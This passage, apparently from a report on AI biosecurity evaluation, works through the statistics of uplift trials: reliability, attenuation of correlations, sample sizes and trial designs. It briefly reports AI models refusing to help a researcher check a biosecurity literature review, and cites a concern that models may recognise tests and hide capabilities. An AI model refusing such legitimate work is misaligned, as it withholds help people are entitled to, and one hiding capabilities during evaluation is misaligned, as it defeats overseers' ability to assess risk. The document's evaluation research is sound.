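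The other three trials look precise because their standard errors leave out each trial's biggest problem. In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, the ratio of assisted to control scores ranged from 0.9 to 5.4 depending on the benchmark. Developers who relied heavily on AI stayed away from METR's second trial, which introduced bias rather than noise. The Oxford trial's 1,298 participants worked on only ten scenarios. Any reliability calculated from these standard errors alone is therefore an upper limit on the true reliability.

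### Reliability and attenuation

To check a screen, researchers would run trials on several models and compare each model's measured uplift with its score. How much the noise matters then depends on how much the models really differ. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of measurements that reflects real differences and not noise:

Reliability = σ² / (σ² + SE²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true uplift across models and SE is the standard error of each trial. If σ and SE are equal, half of the variation in the results is noise and the reliability is 0.5.

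Suppose that each trial result is a true uplift plus an error, and each screen score is a true capability plus another error. The errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values. The covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, is then the same on average for the measured values as for the true ones, because unrelated errors add nothing to it. But a correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and noise makes those larger. Each measured standard deviation is the true one divided by the square root of the reliability, so

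Observed correlation = true correlation × √( trial reliability × screen reliability )

Noise in two measures weakens the observed correlation between them, a result the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. If the trials and the screen both have a reliability of 0.5, a perfect correlation between their true scores will appear as 0.5.

### A worked example

The interval that Hong and colleagues published for Active Site's primary endpoint implies a standard error of 0.61 for the log risk ratio, slightly less than the 0.65 from the simple formula. Nobody has run a trial like this on a series of separate models, so the true variation between models has to be an assumption. Suppose the standard deviation of log uplift is 0.4, which puts about two-thirds of the models within a factor of 1.5 of the average. The reliability is then

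0.4² / (0.4² + 0.61²) = 0.16 / 0.53 = 0.30

If the screen has no noise and its true correlation with uplift is 0.9, the expected correlation with the trial results is 0.9 × √0.30, or 0.49.

Testing only a few models adds a separate uncertainty. Statisticians usually calculate the interval for a correlation with Fisher's transformation, which gives a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. With eight models and a measured correlation of 0.49, the 95% interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.89, so a team with this result couldn't tell whether the screen was excellent or worthless.

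Testing more models would narrow the interval but would not correct the attenuation. With 100 models, the interval around 0.49 would run from 0.33 to 0.63, which excludes the true value of 0.9. With perfect trials of only eight models, the expected correlation would be right, but the interval would still run from 0.53 to 0.98.

The next table varies the assumption about how much models differ and adds the pooled Active Site estimate, which has a standard error of 0.32. The true correlation is always 0.9, the screen has no noise, and the intervals are for eight models.

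| True standard deviation of log uplift | SE 0.61: reliability | SE 0.61: correlation (95% interval) | SE 0.32: reliability | SE 0.32: correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.28 (−0.53 to 0.82) | 0.28 | 0.48 (−0.34 to 0.88) |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.49 (−0.33 to 0.89) | 0.61 | 0.70 (0.00 to 0.94) |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.63 (−0.13 to 0.92) | 0.78 | 0.79 (0.20 to 0.96) |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.72 (0.02 to 0.94) | 0.86 | 0.84 (0.32 to 0.97) |

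Pooling makes the estimate much more precise, but partly because the statistical model assumes that AI has similar effects on different tasks. If one AI model is good at explaining cell culture and another at planning a cloning experiment, pooling could hide the differences that a screen should predict.

The limited evidence on how much models differ suggests that a standard deviation of 0.4 may be too high for models of the same generation. Anthropic's planning trials gave uplift ratios of 1.53, 1.70 and 2.53 for three of its 2025 models. The logs of these ratios have a standard deviation of 0.27, some of which is noise. Without the noise it would be roughly 0.2 or less, although three models from one developer are a poor guide to the whole range.

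### Few models and a narrow range

Anthropic published both a virology trial result and an exact benchmark score for only three models, which is too few for Fisher's formula to give a confidence interval for the correlation. The Active Site trial can't add a fourth because it used a mixture of models. Even with four models, a measured correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to nearly 1.

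Developers also have little reason to spend millions of dollars testing weak models on people. If they run trials only on models near the frontier, the scores cover a narrower range and the correlation falls, even if the relationship between score and uplift stays the same. If the spread of scores in the worked example is halved and its other assumptions stay the same, the true correlation among the remaining models is 0.72 instead of 0.9. These models also differ less in uplift, so the reliability of the trials drops from 0.30 to 0.14 and the expected correlation from 0.49 to 0.27.

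The screen is also less reliable when models' true scores span a narrow range. A model that answers half of 100 questions correctly has a standard error of 5 percentage points, if the questions are a random sample of those it could have been asked. This error matters little when true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, because the reliability is then 0.90. When the standard deviation is only 5 points, the reliability is 0.50, and the correlation of 0.49 in the worked example falls to 0.35, before accounting for the narrower range of uplift. The real loss is somewhat smaller because all models answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers every score.

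*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how well each question distinguishes stronger from weaker test takers. It found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer distinguished between current models, while a smaller set of difficult ones still did. If every current model solves the same 70 of a benchmark's 100 questions, only the other 30 can help compare those models. Anyone correlating scores with uplift would do better to use only the questions that still distinguish between models, as long as they choose them before seeing the trial results.

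### Different trials for different models

The calculation so far assumes that every model goes through the same trial. In practice, one model has a result from a two-day planning exercise, another from a four-day virology task and a third from a laboratory. The comparison between the Active Site and benchmark trials suggested that changing the endpoint, participants and setting typically moves a result by a factor of about 1.8, or 0.59 on the log scale. If each model has its own trial, this variation acts as noise. With a standard error of 0.32 and the earlier assumption of 0.4 for true differences, the added noise lowers the expected correlation from 0.70 to 0.46. Even with unlimited participants in every trial, the correlation would reach only 0.51.

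Putting several models into one trial avoids this and requires only one control arm. If the shared control arm happens to do badly, every model's measured uplift rises by the same factor, so the error cancels when researchers compare models, though the absolute level of uplift remains just as uncertain. In Active Site's data, the control arm, with five successes, accounts for about 44% of the variance of the log risk ratio. If eight models had shared that arm, with 77 people using each model, the reliability in the worked example would rise from about 0.3 to 0.4 and the expected correlation from 0.49 to 0.57.

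### A correlation that comes from the calendar

A shared trend over time can make the correlation too large rather than too small. Newer models tend to score higher on nearly every benchmark, and they probably also help people more. If a steady upward trend accounts for 70% of the variation in screen scores and 70% of the variation in true uplift, and the remaining variation in each is unrelated, the two will have a correlation of 0.7. Scores on chess puzzles would correlate with uplift just as strongly if they followed the trend as closely, and the models' release dates would correlate with it at least as strongly.

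Whether this correlation validates the screen depends on what the screen is for. Rising general ability may cause both trends, and a developer who wants to know roughly when models will become dangerous can use any measure that rises with it. But developers mostly need to decide which of several models released around the same time require stronger safeguards, so the screen has to predict uplift better than the release date does.

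Researchers can test this by removing the trend from both sets of numbers and correlating what is left, but doing so reduces reliability further. If the trend accounts for 70% of the true variation in uplift, removing it lowers the reliability in the worked example from 0.30 to 0.11, and a true correlation of 0.9 between the remainders would appear as 0.30. With eight models, researchers would have practically no chance of detecting that correlation. Comparing large and small models released in the same month would be more informative than following one developer's flagship over several years.

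Changes in the trials themselves can add to the trend or hide it. Participants become more skilled with AI over time, which would raise measured uplift even for an unchanged model. Refusals to work without AI, as in METR's second developer trial, tend to lower measured uplift.

### When a missed effect looks like a false alarm

Researchers can also reduce each trial to a positive or negative result and count how often the screen's result matches it. Suppose that ten of 20 models double people's success rate and the other ten have no effect. The screen flags nine of the ten dangerous models and one of the harmless ones, so it classifies 90% of the models correctly. Suppose also that each trial has a 25% chance of detecting a doubling and a 5% chance of a false positive.

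| | Compared with the truth | Compared with trials with 25% power | Compared with trials with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings that turn out correct | 90% | 23% | 73% |
| Models on which the screen agrees | 90% | 58% | 80% |
| Models on which a screen that never gives a warning agrees | 50% | 85% | 58% |

When the trials have 25% power, more than three-quarters of the good screen's warnings look like false alarms, and the useless screen scores much higher. At the conventional 80% power, the good screen scores higher, though more than a quarter of its warnings still look like false alarms.

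Doctors have the same difficulty when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older one that misses many cases, which they call an imperfect reference standard. If they know how often the reference is wrong, they can correct for it:

True share of correct warnings = (confirmed share − false-positive rate) / (power − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.25 − 0.05), or 90%, which is correct. But only ten models set off a warning, and the trials can confirm only a whole number of them. One confirmation gives 25%, two give 75%, and three give an impossible 125%. The power also depends on the size of the true effect, which the trial was meant to measure.

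SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* warns that people may read a negative trial as showing no risk when its design could not have detected one. It counts only Active Site's uplift trial as large enough. By the standard of the worked example, even that trial is not large enough, since a set of trials with the same precision on the primary endpoint would have a reliability of only 0.30.

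A reference standard can also contain mistakes that its standard error does not reflect. Rodriguez and colleagues found one in Active Site's original count of workable cloning plans. Anyone who had judged a benchmark of cloning questions against that count would have concluded that the models' advice was usually good enough.

### Correcting for attenuation

Spearman's formula can also be rearranged to estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by √(trial reliability × screen reliability). In the worked example, 0.49/√0.30 recovers the true correlation of about 0.9.

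The correction also widens the interval, because it divides both ends by the same factor. The range of −0.33 to 0.89 becomes −0.60 to 1.62, and the part above 1 is meaningless because no correlation can exceed 1. The result also depends heavily on the assumed variation between models. The observed correlation of 0.49 corrects to 0.62 if the true standard deviation of log uplift is 0.8, and to about 1.6 if it is 0.2.

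Researchers could try to estimate the reliability from the trials by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the results. But with eight trials like those in the example, about one time in three the variance of the results would be smaller than the noise variance. The estimated reliability would then be zero or negative, making the correction impossible. The correction is a reasonable way to show how strong a correlation might be, but a poor basis for declaring a screen valid.

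### Fitting a line instead

Meta-regression fits a line through the results of several studies, giving more weight to the precise ones. Noise in the trials scatters the points above and below the line but doesn't make the line flatter on average, although noise in the screen does. The slope, which is how much uplift rises with the score, therefore avoids the attenuation that reduced the correlation from 0.9 to 0.49.

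In the example, a score one standard deviation higher goes with a 0.36 increase in log uplift, which multiplies uplift by 1.43. With eight trials and a standard error of 0.61 per trial, the 95% interval for that factor runs from about 0.8 to 2.6. With a standard error of 0.32 per trial, it runs from 1.02 to 2.0. The estimate is unbiased in both cases, and the interval accurately reflects its uncertainty.

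The usual weight for a study is 1/(SE² + τ²), where SE is the study's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the real differences between studies that the fitted line doesn't explain. If τ is zero, a trial with a standard error of 0.06 counts about 100 times as much as one with 0.61. If τ is 0.59, the value for trials with different endpoints and settings, the more precise trial counts only about twice as much.

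Rare successes cause another problem, because the standard error depends on the number of successes observed. Take two trials with 76 people per arm and five successes in each control arm. If the assisted arms have two and eight successes, the second trial gets more than twice the weight of the first, even if luck is the only difference, and this biases the weighted average upwards. A trial with no successes in one arm has no log ratio. Models that work with the raw counts handle both problems better than weighted averages.

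### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have spent decades on the similar question of when a quick measurement, such as blood pressure, can stand in for an outcome that takes years to observe, such as a stroke. They call the quick measurement a surrogate endpoint. Patients with better values on a surrogate can do better even though a treatment that improves those values doesn't help them. In the late 1980s, doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a bad sign, and some drugs suppressed them well. A large US trial then found that the drugs increased deaths.

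The accepted test of a surrogate measure is to collect many randomised trials and check whether the treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the real outcome more. For AI, each model corresponds to a treatment, its screen score to the surrogate, and its measured uplift to the real outcome.

SecureBio hopes to find "correlates of uplift" that anyone could measure cheaply on each new model. It compares them to antibody levels, which developers can often use to judge a new vaccine because earlier trials have linked those levels to protection. To find such correlates, SecureBio suggests searching trial transcripts for points where one model misled people and another did not, then checking whether benchmark questions on the same topic show the same difference between the models.

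The comparison with vaccine trials is useful, but it makes uplift trials look more informative than they are. Each vaccinated person has their own antibody level, so a single trial can relate thousands of levels to thousands of outcomes. In an uplift trial, everyone in the assisted arm uses the same model, so there is only one benchmark score to relate to their outcomes. The closest equivalent to an antibody level is the quality of the advice each person received, which researchers can grade from the transcripts. That would show whether good advice leads to success, but researchers would still have to show that models with higher scores give novices better advice.

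A safety team needs a prediction for a new model, with limits. Suppose the average risk ratio across eight trials is 1.42 and the other numbers are those of the worked example. With a standard error of 0.61, the upper 95% limit for a new model with an average score is a risk ratio of about 2.8. The screen could therefore rule out a tripling for that model, even though the correlation looks weak. But no score, however low, would rule out a doubling, because the fitted line is too uncertain. With a standard error of 0.32, a score one standard deviation below the average would lower the upper limit to about 1.9.

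Such a prediction assumes that new models resemble the old ones. SecureBio points out that companies have more reason to influence benchmark results once regulation depends on them, and that models may recognise a test and hide what they can do. A drug can't recognise a test or hide its effects. A screen validated on 2026 models would therefore need new trials from time to time to show that it still works.

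### Evidence from coding and office work

The closest thing to a proper validation comes from harmless tasks, where researchers have tested several models in one experiment. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) describes an experiment with 243 programmers in seven groups, six of which had some form of AI help. People completed the most tasks with GPT-3.5 models, which had higher benchmark scores, and the fewest with the weak CodeLlama-7b. But even when models had very different benchmark scores, the results of the people using them were hard to tell apart. With about 30 people per group, a comparison of two groups had 80% power only for differences of at least about 0.7 standard deviations, so noise alone could explain why most groups looked alike.

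In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers work with one of 13 models or none, and experts graded the results. Having a model raised grades by 0.34 standard deviations. Models trained with more computing power produced better work on their own, but people produced no better work with them than with models trained on less. Merali concludes that users settle for good-enough work and don't get everything they could from a better model.

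The pay scheme may have encouraged that, since a grade of 5 out of 7 earned the same bonus as a 7, but it can't be the whole explanation. The average grade with AI was only 3.9, so most people could still have earned more. Noise may also have contributed. If the groups were equal, each had about 36 people, and the standard error of a group's average grade was 0.17 standard deviations. If the models' true effects on quality differed by 0.1 standard deviations, the reliability would be 0.26, and a ranking of the 13 models would mostly reflect chance. A line fitted through all the assisted participants is much more precise and could detect a rise in quality of about 0.13 standard deviations for each standard deviation of training compute (on a log scale). Merali's flat result is therefore decent evidence against a steep relationship.

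Task time did fall, by 8% for each year later that a model was released. The p-value of about 0.04 implies a confidence interval from almost zero to about 15%. Merali also coded the control group, which had no AI, as zero months, the same as a model released in November 2022. Part of the slope may therefore come from the difference between having AI and not having it, which is not evidence of whether a score can distinguish one model from another.

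Hua followed developers through a series of model upgrades, each of which raised the SWE-Bench Pro score by 5 to 18 points. The share of proposed changes accepted within a week did not rise significantly after any of them. Across the five upgrades in the main analysis, it fell by 0.9 percentage points (interval −1.9 to +0.2), and the five results did not differ significantly. When results vary no more than they would by chance, their reliability is close to zero and they can't correlate with automated scores. Before upgrading, 84% of the developers had already had every change accepted, so their acceptance rate couldn't rise.

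### Biology has too few trials to correlate

By mid-2026 researchers had published about 11 controlled trials of AI's effect on biology tasks. Only the Los Alamos and Active Site trials took place in a physical laboratory, and neither included experts. The others range from forecasting exercises to attack plans, and several models appear in only one trial. Plotting all 11 on a single graph would combine all the problems described above.

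Participants in an uplift trial could easily run into refusals that a benchmark run on an unfiltered version of the model would not predict. Turner (2026) ran into such refusals while working on *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, which reviews hundreds of papers on what biosecurity tests of AI measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner had planned to check the review with a team of AI agents, but nearly every model refused to continue because of the subject, so Turner did the checking by hand.

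Turner also leads a project that should supply some of the missing evidence. The UVA School of Data Science announced it in October 2026 in *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. The team plans to recruit about 150 students, mostly from biology and biomedical fields, and randomly assign them to write or troubleshoot laboratory protocols with either a frontier model or only web search. Signature Science, Turner's former employer, will score each protocol and then try to carry it out in the lab without knowing which group it came from. All the experiments will use harmless organisms and standard cell lines.

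The trial will be about the same size as Active Site's. Its main strength is that every protocol will have both a written score and a laboratory result. If the two have a correlation of 0.5 across 150 protocols, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.37 to 0.61. Nobody has measured how well a graded plan predicts success in the laboratory, although Anthropic and others have relied on such plans for years. Laboratory results are also noisy, because a sound protocol sometimes fails even when experts carry it out. Repeating a sample of the protocols would show how much this noise weakens the correlation.

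The project's stated aim is to find out how well benchmark scores predict what people can do with a model, so the number of models matters more than the number of students. If everyone in the assisted arm uses the same frontier model, the trial will add only one point to the graph of trial results against benchmark scores. Dividing the 75 assisted students among five models would add five points, each based on 15 people. The standard error of each model's average score would be about 0.26 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of the models' true averages would have to be at least that large for the reliability to reach 0.5.

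## How large a decisive trial would have to be

The number of people a trial needs depends on the question it is meant to answer. A developer may want to know whether a model gives any uplift, whether a new model gives more uplift than the last one, or whether a screen's scores predict uplift across many models. The required sizes range from about a hundred people to tens of thousands. These sizes assume 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level unless stated otherwise.

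### Does this model give uplift?

For a yes-or-no endpoint, the number of people in each arm is

n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates in the control and assisted arms. The 7.85 is the square of 2.8 (before rounding), the multiple that gives the minimum detectable effect. The table uses the 6.6% base rate from the Active Site trial.

| True rate in the assisted arm | Change from 6.6% | People per arm |
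|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 1.4-fold | 1,640 |
| 9.9% | 1.5-fold | 1,090 |
| 13.2% | Doubling | 320 |
| 19.8% | Tripling | 100 |
| 33% | Fivefold | 32 |

Active Site's trial had 153 participants. It would have needed about 640 to detect a doubling and about 3,300 to detect a 1.4-fold rise, which is close to its pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task. With Fisher's exact test, which the team used, detecting a doubling would take roughly 30 more people per arm.

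Planners may find it easier to count successes than participants. For base rates between 5% and 10%, detecting a doubling takes roughly 60 to 65 successes across the two arms combined; Active Site had nine. At a base rate of 5%, getting that many successes would take about 430 people per arm.

Trials that measure outcomes as scores need fewer people. To detect an effect of d standard deviations, a trial needs 15.7/d² people in each arm. That is 63 people for an effect of 0.5, 175 for 0.3 and 393 for 0.2. The median study that practitioners discussed with Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants. With 55 in each arm, it could reliably detect effects no smaller than about 0.53 standard deviations.

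Kelly and colleagues warn that testing an interaction, such as whether a model helps novices more than experts, takes about four times the sample needed to test a main effect. Each subgroup contains only half the participants, and the comparison between subgroups combines the noise of both. The fourfold figure assumes that the interaction is as large as the main effect. An interaction half that size takes 16 times the main effect's sample.

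A trial meant to reassure people has to rule out a gain of a given size, not just fail to find one. If the model has no effect and 6.6% of participants in each arm succeed, a trial needs about 220 people per arm to have an 80% chance of excluding a gain of 6.6 percentage points. Excluding a gain of 15 points takes only about 43 per arm, which is why Active Site could do it.

The required size depends more on which effect matters than on any statistical refinement. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and gives a fivefold increase as an example. From a base rate of 6.6%, detecting a fivefold increase at that power takes about 60 people per arm with an exact test, so Active Site's trial was big enough to do it. A developer who would worry about a doubling needs about 530 per arm for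 the same power.

Vaccaro and colleagues also propose treating the uplift ratio as infinite when people cannot do a task at all without the model, and giving such cases the highest scrutiny. In a small trial, chance alone could easily trigger this warning. With ten people per arm and a true success rate of 6.6% in both arms, one trial in four would have no successes in the control arm and at least one in the assisted arm.

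### Does one model give more than another?

Success rates may differ much less between successive models than between using a model and using none. If 10% of people succeed with the old model and 13% with the new one, a trial needs about 1,770 people per model to detect the difference. Forecasters expect the success rate in repeats of the Active Site trial to rise from 7% in 2026 to 11% in 2030, and detecting even that rise would take about 800 people per model.

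The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a mean score of 6.6 for the ten participants who used Kimi K3 and 0.4 for the ten who used Beam. Eight of the Kimi users scored zero, so the other two must have averaged 33. The 6.2-point gap has a standard error of at least 4.4 and is not significant. If the gap is real, and scores vary no more than that minimum implies, about 40 people per model would have been enough to detect it.

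Comparing two models takes far fewer people when a single trial randomly assigns each person to one model or the other. If each model instead has its own trial with its own control arm, the difference between the two uplifts contains the noise of four arms rather than two. Detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations between the models then takes 1,400 people, compared with 350 in the single trial. For success rates of 10% and 13%, with 6.6% in each control arm, the totals are about 11,400 and 3,540.

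If developers also want to measure each model's uplift over no AI, several models can share one control arm. The table gives the total number of people needed to detect an uplift of 0.3 standard deviations for every model, without correcting for multiple comparisons.

| Models tested | Separate control arms | One shared control arm of equal size | One larger shared control arm |
|---|---|---|---|
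| 2 | 700 | 525 | 510 |
| 5 | 1,750 | 1,050 | 920 |
| 8 | 2,800 | 1,575 | 1,280 |

In the last column, the control arm is larger than each assisted arm by a factor of the square root of the number of models, because every comparison uses it. With five models, the trial would need 283 control participants and 127 people per model. A weak control arm would inflate all five uplift estimates.

Adding another model to a trial without recruiting more participants leaves fewer for each model. Active Site's 153 participants, for example, would have made four arms of only about 38. METR writes that adding a model is straightforward once participants have been recruited, because most of a trial's costs are fixed. This is true of the logistics, but it doesn't make up for the statistical power lost with smaller arms.

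### Does a screen predict uplift across models?

For this question, each model is one observation. Suppose a screen's true correlation with uplift is 0.8 (explaining 64% of the variation), and researchers want to show that it is better than a mediocre screen with a correlation of 0.5 (explaining 25%). With noiseless trials, they need about 29 models. In the earlier worked example, noise in the trials multiplied every correlation by 0.55. That would reduce the observed correlations to 0.44 and 0.275, and researchers would need about 220 models to tell them apart.

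The calculation uses Fisher's transformation and assumes that the screen has no noise, that every model goes through the same trial and that the models are independent. Several models from one developer, trained on similar data, would add less information than the same number of independent models. The calculation also assumes that researchers know the factor of 0.55. If they don't, they can't tell whether a measured correlation of 0.44 comes from a good screen and noisy trials or from a worse screen and less noisy trials.

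Making each trial bigger is an inefficient way to reduce the number of models needed. Raising the reliability of the trials from 0.3 to 0.8 would cut the number of models from 220 to 48, but a trial like Active Site's would then need about 1,400 people instead of 153. The total would double, from about 34,000 people to 68,000.

The same trade-off appears with a graded endpoint. The next table assumes that the standard deviation of the models' true average effects is 0.2 times that of individual scores, and that all models share a control arm. It shows the power to tell a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.5 when researchers divide a fixed number of assisted participants equally among the models.

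| Models | 1,000 people in total | 3,000 people in total | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 26% | 31% |
| 20 | 30% | 46% | 62% |
| 30 | 35% | 58% | 81% |
| 50 | 40% | 71% | 96% |
| 100 | 44% | 82% | over 99% |

With ten models, power would be only 31% even with unlimited participants. For a given number of participants, testing more models with fewer people each is better, as long as enough models exist. METR's proposed two trials a year, with five models in each, would take about three years to cover 29 models and 22 years to cover 220. By then, developers could learn little about new models from the results for early ones.

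Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from several benchmark scores by fitting a regression to the AI models already tested in trials. With few models, the regression could easily fit well by chance. If five benchmarks have nothing to do with uplift, a regression on eight models will still explain 71% of the variation in uplift on average. To guard against this, researchers would have to choose one or two benchmarks beforehand or check the predictions on models left out of the regression.

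### Ways to need fewer people

| Design | People needed, compared with the plain design | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Five-level endpoint instead of yes or no | 25% | Base rate of 6.6%; the model doubles the odds of passing every level |
| Adjusting scores for skill measured beforehand | 75% | Correlation of 0.5 between skill and score |
| Each person works with and without the model | 25% | Correlation of 0.5 between a person's two results; nothing carries over |
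| One control arm for five models | 52% to 60% | All five models tested together |
| One chance to stop halfway | 90% on average | The effect is as large as planned |

The savings don't all multiply. Comparing people with themselves and adjusting for their skill remove much of the same variation, for example.

Graded endpoints, the first row of the table, would cut the number of participants needed from about 400 per arm to 100, but only if participants reach the levels in roughly equal numbers. A late milestone doesn't provide that. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that in molecular cloning, 24% of Active Site's control arm reached the milestone and 18% completed the task. Using the milestone would have lowered the number needed to detect a doubling from about 89 per arm to 60. In virus production, 13% of the assisted arm reached the milestone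 but 18% met the final criterion, so the milestone wasn't a required step toward it. Experimenters need to check for both problems in a pilot.

Measuring participants' skill before the trial and adjusting for it reduces the required sample by a fraction equal to the square of the measure's correlation with the outcome. A correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%, and halving it takes a correlation of 0.71. Active Site's reasoning test, which participants took at the end, would have cut the sample needed for cell culture by about a tenth. If it predicted the primary endpoint equally well in terms of odds, the reduction there would have been only 2% or 3%, because little of the variation in such a rare outcome is predictable. A short practice task similar to the real one might predict scores better, but it would take more of the participants' time and teach them something.

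Kelly and colleagues also recommend measuring AI skill and subject knowledge before random assignment and balancing the arms on both in trials with fewer than 500 people. Active Site balanced its arms only by whether participants attended in the morning or afternoon. Experimenters can reduce variation further by recruiting people with similar skills, but the result then applies to a narrower group.

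A trial needs fewer people if each participant uses both models, on different tasks. Separating two models that differ by 0.3 standard deviations then takes about 88 people instead of 350. The main danger is that people learn from one task to the next. In the Amazon trial by Gupta and colleagues, which also compared people with themselves, one group planned without a model on the first day and revised the same plan with a model on the second. Nobody revised a plan without a model, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second day, and adding participants would not separate that effect from the model's.

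Active Site's team suggested larger pilots to estimate the base rate better, but a pilot has to be large to narrow down the required trial size. If two of 30 people succeed, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from about 2% to 21%, and a trial could need anywhere from 73 to 1,140 people per arm to detect a doubling of that rate. With seven successes among 100 people, the range is still 130 to 650 per arm.

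A cheaper method is to keep recruiting until the trial has about 65 successes in total, without looking at which arm they came from. This works for any low base rate, but the team has to start without knowing its final budget. Participants also have to join in stages, whereas Active Site randomly assigned all of its participants in one batch.

Pooling five trials of Active Site's size, all with the same protocol, would be enough to detect a model's doubling of a 6.6% base rate. It would take about ten if their endpoints and settings differed as much as those of the existing biology trials seem to. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, argues that uplift estimates from written benchmarks and laboratory work should not be compared directly. It recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

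Shared tasks would make pooling more useful. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a common task library would bring "huge economies of scale". Such a library would also give developers a fixed target to train on, so the tasks would have to stay secret or change regularly. Secrecy also limits pooling because some results may never be published. The teams behind three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews did not expect to publish them at all.

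A team that checks its results five times and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 raises its false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%. With a single check halfway, a standard remedy is to stop only if the p-value is below about 0.005, and otherwise to continue to the end and use a threshold just under 0.05. If the effect is as large as planned, this design needs about 10% fewer participants on average.

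Stopping a trial for lack of promise reduces the number of participants more when the model doesn't help. If the team stops whenever the assisted arm is behind at the halfway point, a trial of a useless model needs 25% fewer participants on average, and the rule lowers power by at most about 2 percentage points. But trials that stop early because of a striking result tend to overestimate the effect. That may be acceptable for a decision about safeguards, but it leaves anyone checking a screen with a biased estimate.

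### What gets in the way

The largest samples needed are possible to recruit. Of the 16 studies covered in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, three had more than 1,000 participants, and one had nearly 5,000. Large samples are harder to get in biology, the main subject of six of the studies, because participants may need to spend weeks in a laboratory. Some of the people researchers most want to study are also hard to recruit. One practitioner recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much, and nobody can recruit a representative sample of attackers.

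A bigger trial may also take longer, which makes the model more likely to change before the trial ends. With batches the size of Active Site's, 640 people would need five eight-week batches, the last only partly full, which would take 40 weeks if run one after another. If the provider updates the model for everyone at once, the comparison is still fair, but the product being tested changes during the trial. If only some participants get the update, or later recruits get a different version, people in the assisted arm no longer all receive the same treatment. The practitioners suggest that developers guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study.

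A trial also needs more participants if some of the control group uses AI anyway. If a fifth of the control group secretly gets the full benefit of a model, the measured effect shrinks to 80% of its true size, and the trial needs 1.56 times as many people. If a tenth of the assisted group also ignores the model, the trial needs about twice as many people as it would with full compliance. One practitioner expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where people in the control group can't easily get the drug.

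The practitioners' remedies include restricted laptops, blocked websites, separate schedules for the two arms, and an amnesty after the trial that lets participants admit to cheating without losing their pay. Researchers can use these admissions to estimate how much cheating diluted the measured effect. Excluding those who confess could make the remaining groups less comparable.

For harmless tasks, companies could get large samples almost for free by randomising the order in which customers receive a new model. One practitioner pointed out that companies often release products in stages anyway. Companies could hardly use this method for dangerous tasks. Customers would also choose their own work, so the trial might have no common endpoint.

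METR draws five lessons from the Active Site trial, the first being that rigorous trials don't fit commercial release schedules. A company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. METR proposes two trials a year, but only for releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. After a worrying result, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

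METR's second lesson is that skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, are scarcer than money. If half of Active Site's $1.9 million cost was fixed, a version with 640 participants would cost about $5 million, which is little for a large AI company. Finding a team to supervise four times as many novices in a laboratory may be harder.

Many important threats will need much more difficult trials, such as ones in which teams of experts work on new designs. The unit of analysis would then be the team, so detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations would take 63 teams per arm, or 378 experts across two arms with teams of three. There may not be that many suitable people willing to take part, so small pilots and detailed observation will probably have to provide most of the evidence.

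METR's fourth lesson is that trials should not replace other evidence. Its last lesson is that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. Having safeguards ready also makes a false alarm less disruptive, which affects how large a trial has to be.

METR mentions that a trial could run continuously, with new participants joining as new models come out. That design would suit early stopping rules and a control arm shared across models. But each model would need control participants from the same period, because people keep getting better at using AI and search engines keep changing.

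### Significance or acceptable error rates

Researchers disagree about which mistakes a trial should guard against. Kelly and colleagues guard mainly against false alarms, which are positive results for models that have no effect, with their threshold of 0.005. Vaccaro and colleagues think missing a dangerous model is the worse mistake, so they keep the threshold at 0.05 but want 95% power and lenient corrections for multiple tests. The table shows what each standard requires to detect a doubling from 6.6%.

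| Standard | False alarms | Missed doublings | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional: threshold 0.05, 80% power | 2.5% | 20% | 320 |
| Kelly and colleagues' threshold, 80% power | 0.25% | 20% | 540 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | 2.5% | 5% | 530 |
| Both of the stricter standards | 0.25% | 5% | 800 |
| Accepting more false alarms | 10% | 5% | 350 |
| Accepting more of both errors | 10% | 20% | 180 |

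The table's most attractive design for a safety decision has 350 people per arm. It needs 9% more people than the conventional design and cuts the share of missed doublings from 20% to 5%, but it produces four times as many false alarms.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose one model in ten doubles the success rate, the others have no effect, and missing a dangerous model is 20 times as harmful as restricting a harmless one. With 320 people per arm, the best rule is to restrict any model whose one-sided p-value is below about 0.13. This rule misses 5% of the dangerous models and restricts 13% of the harmless ones. The expected harm from errors is half what it would be under the conventional significance threshold.

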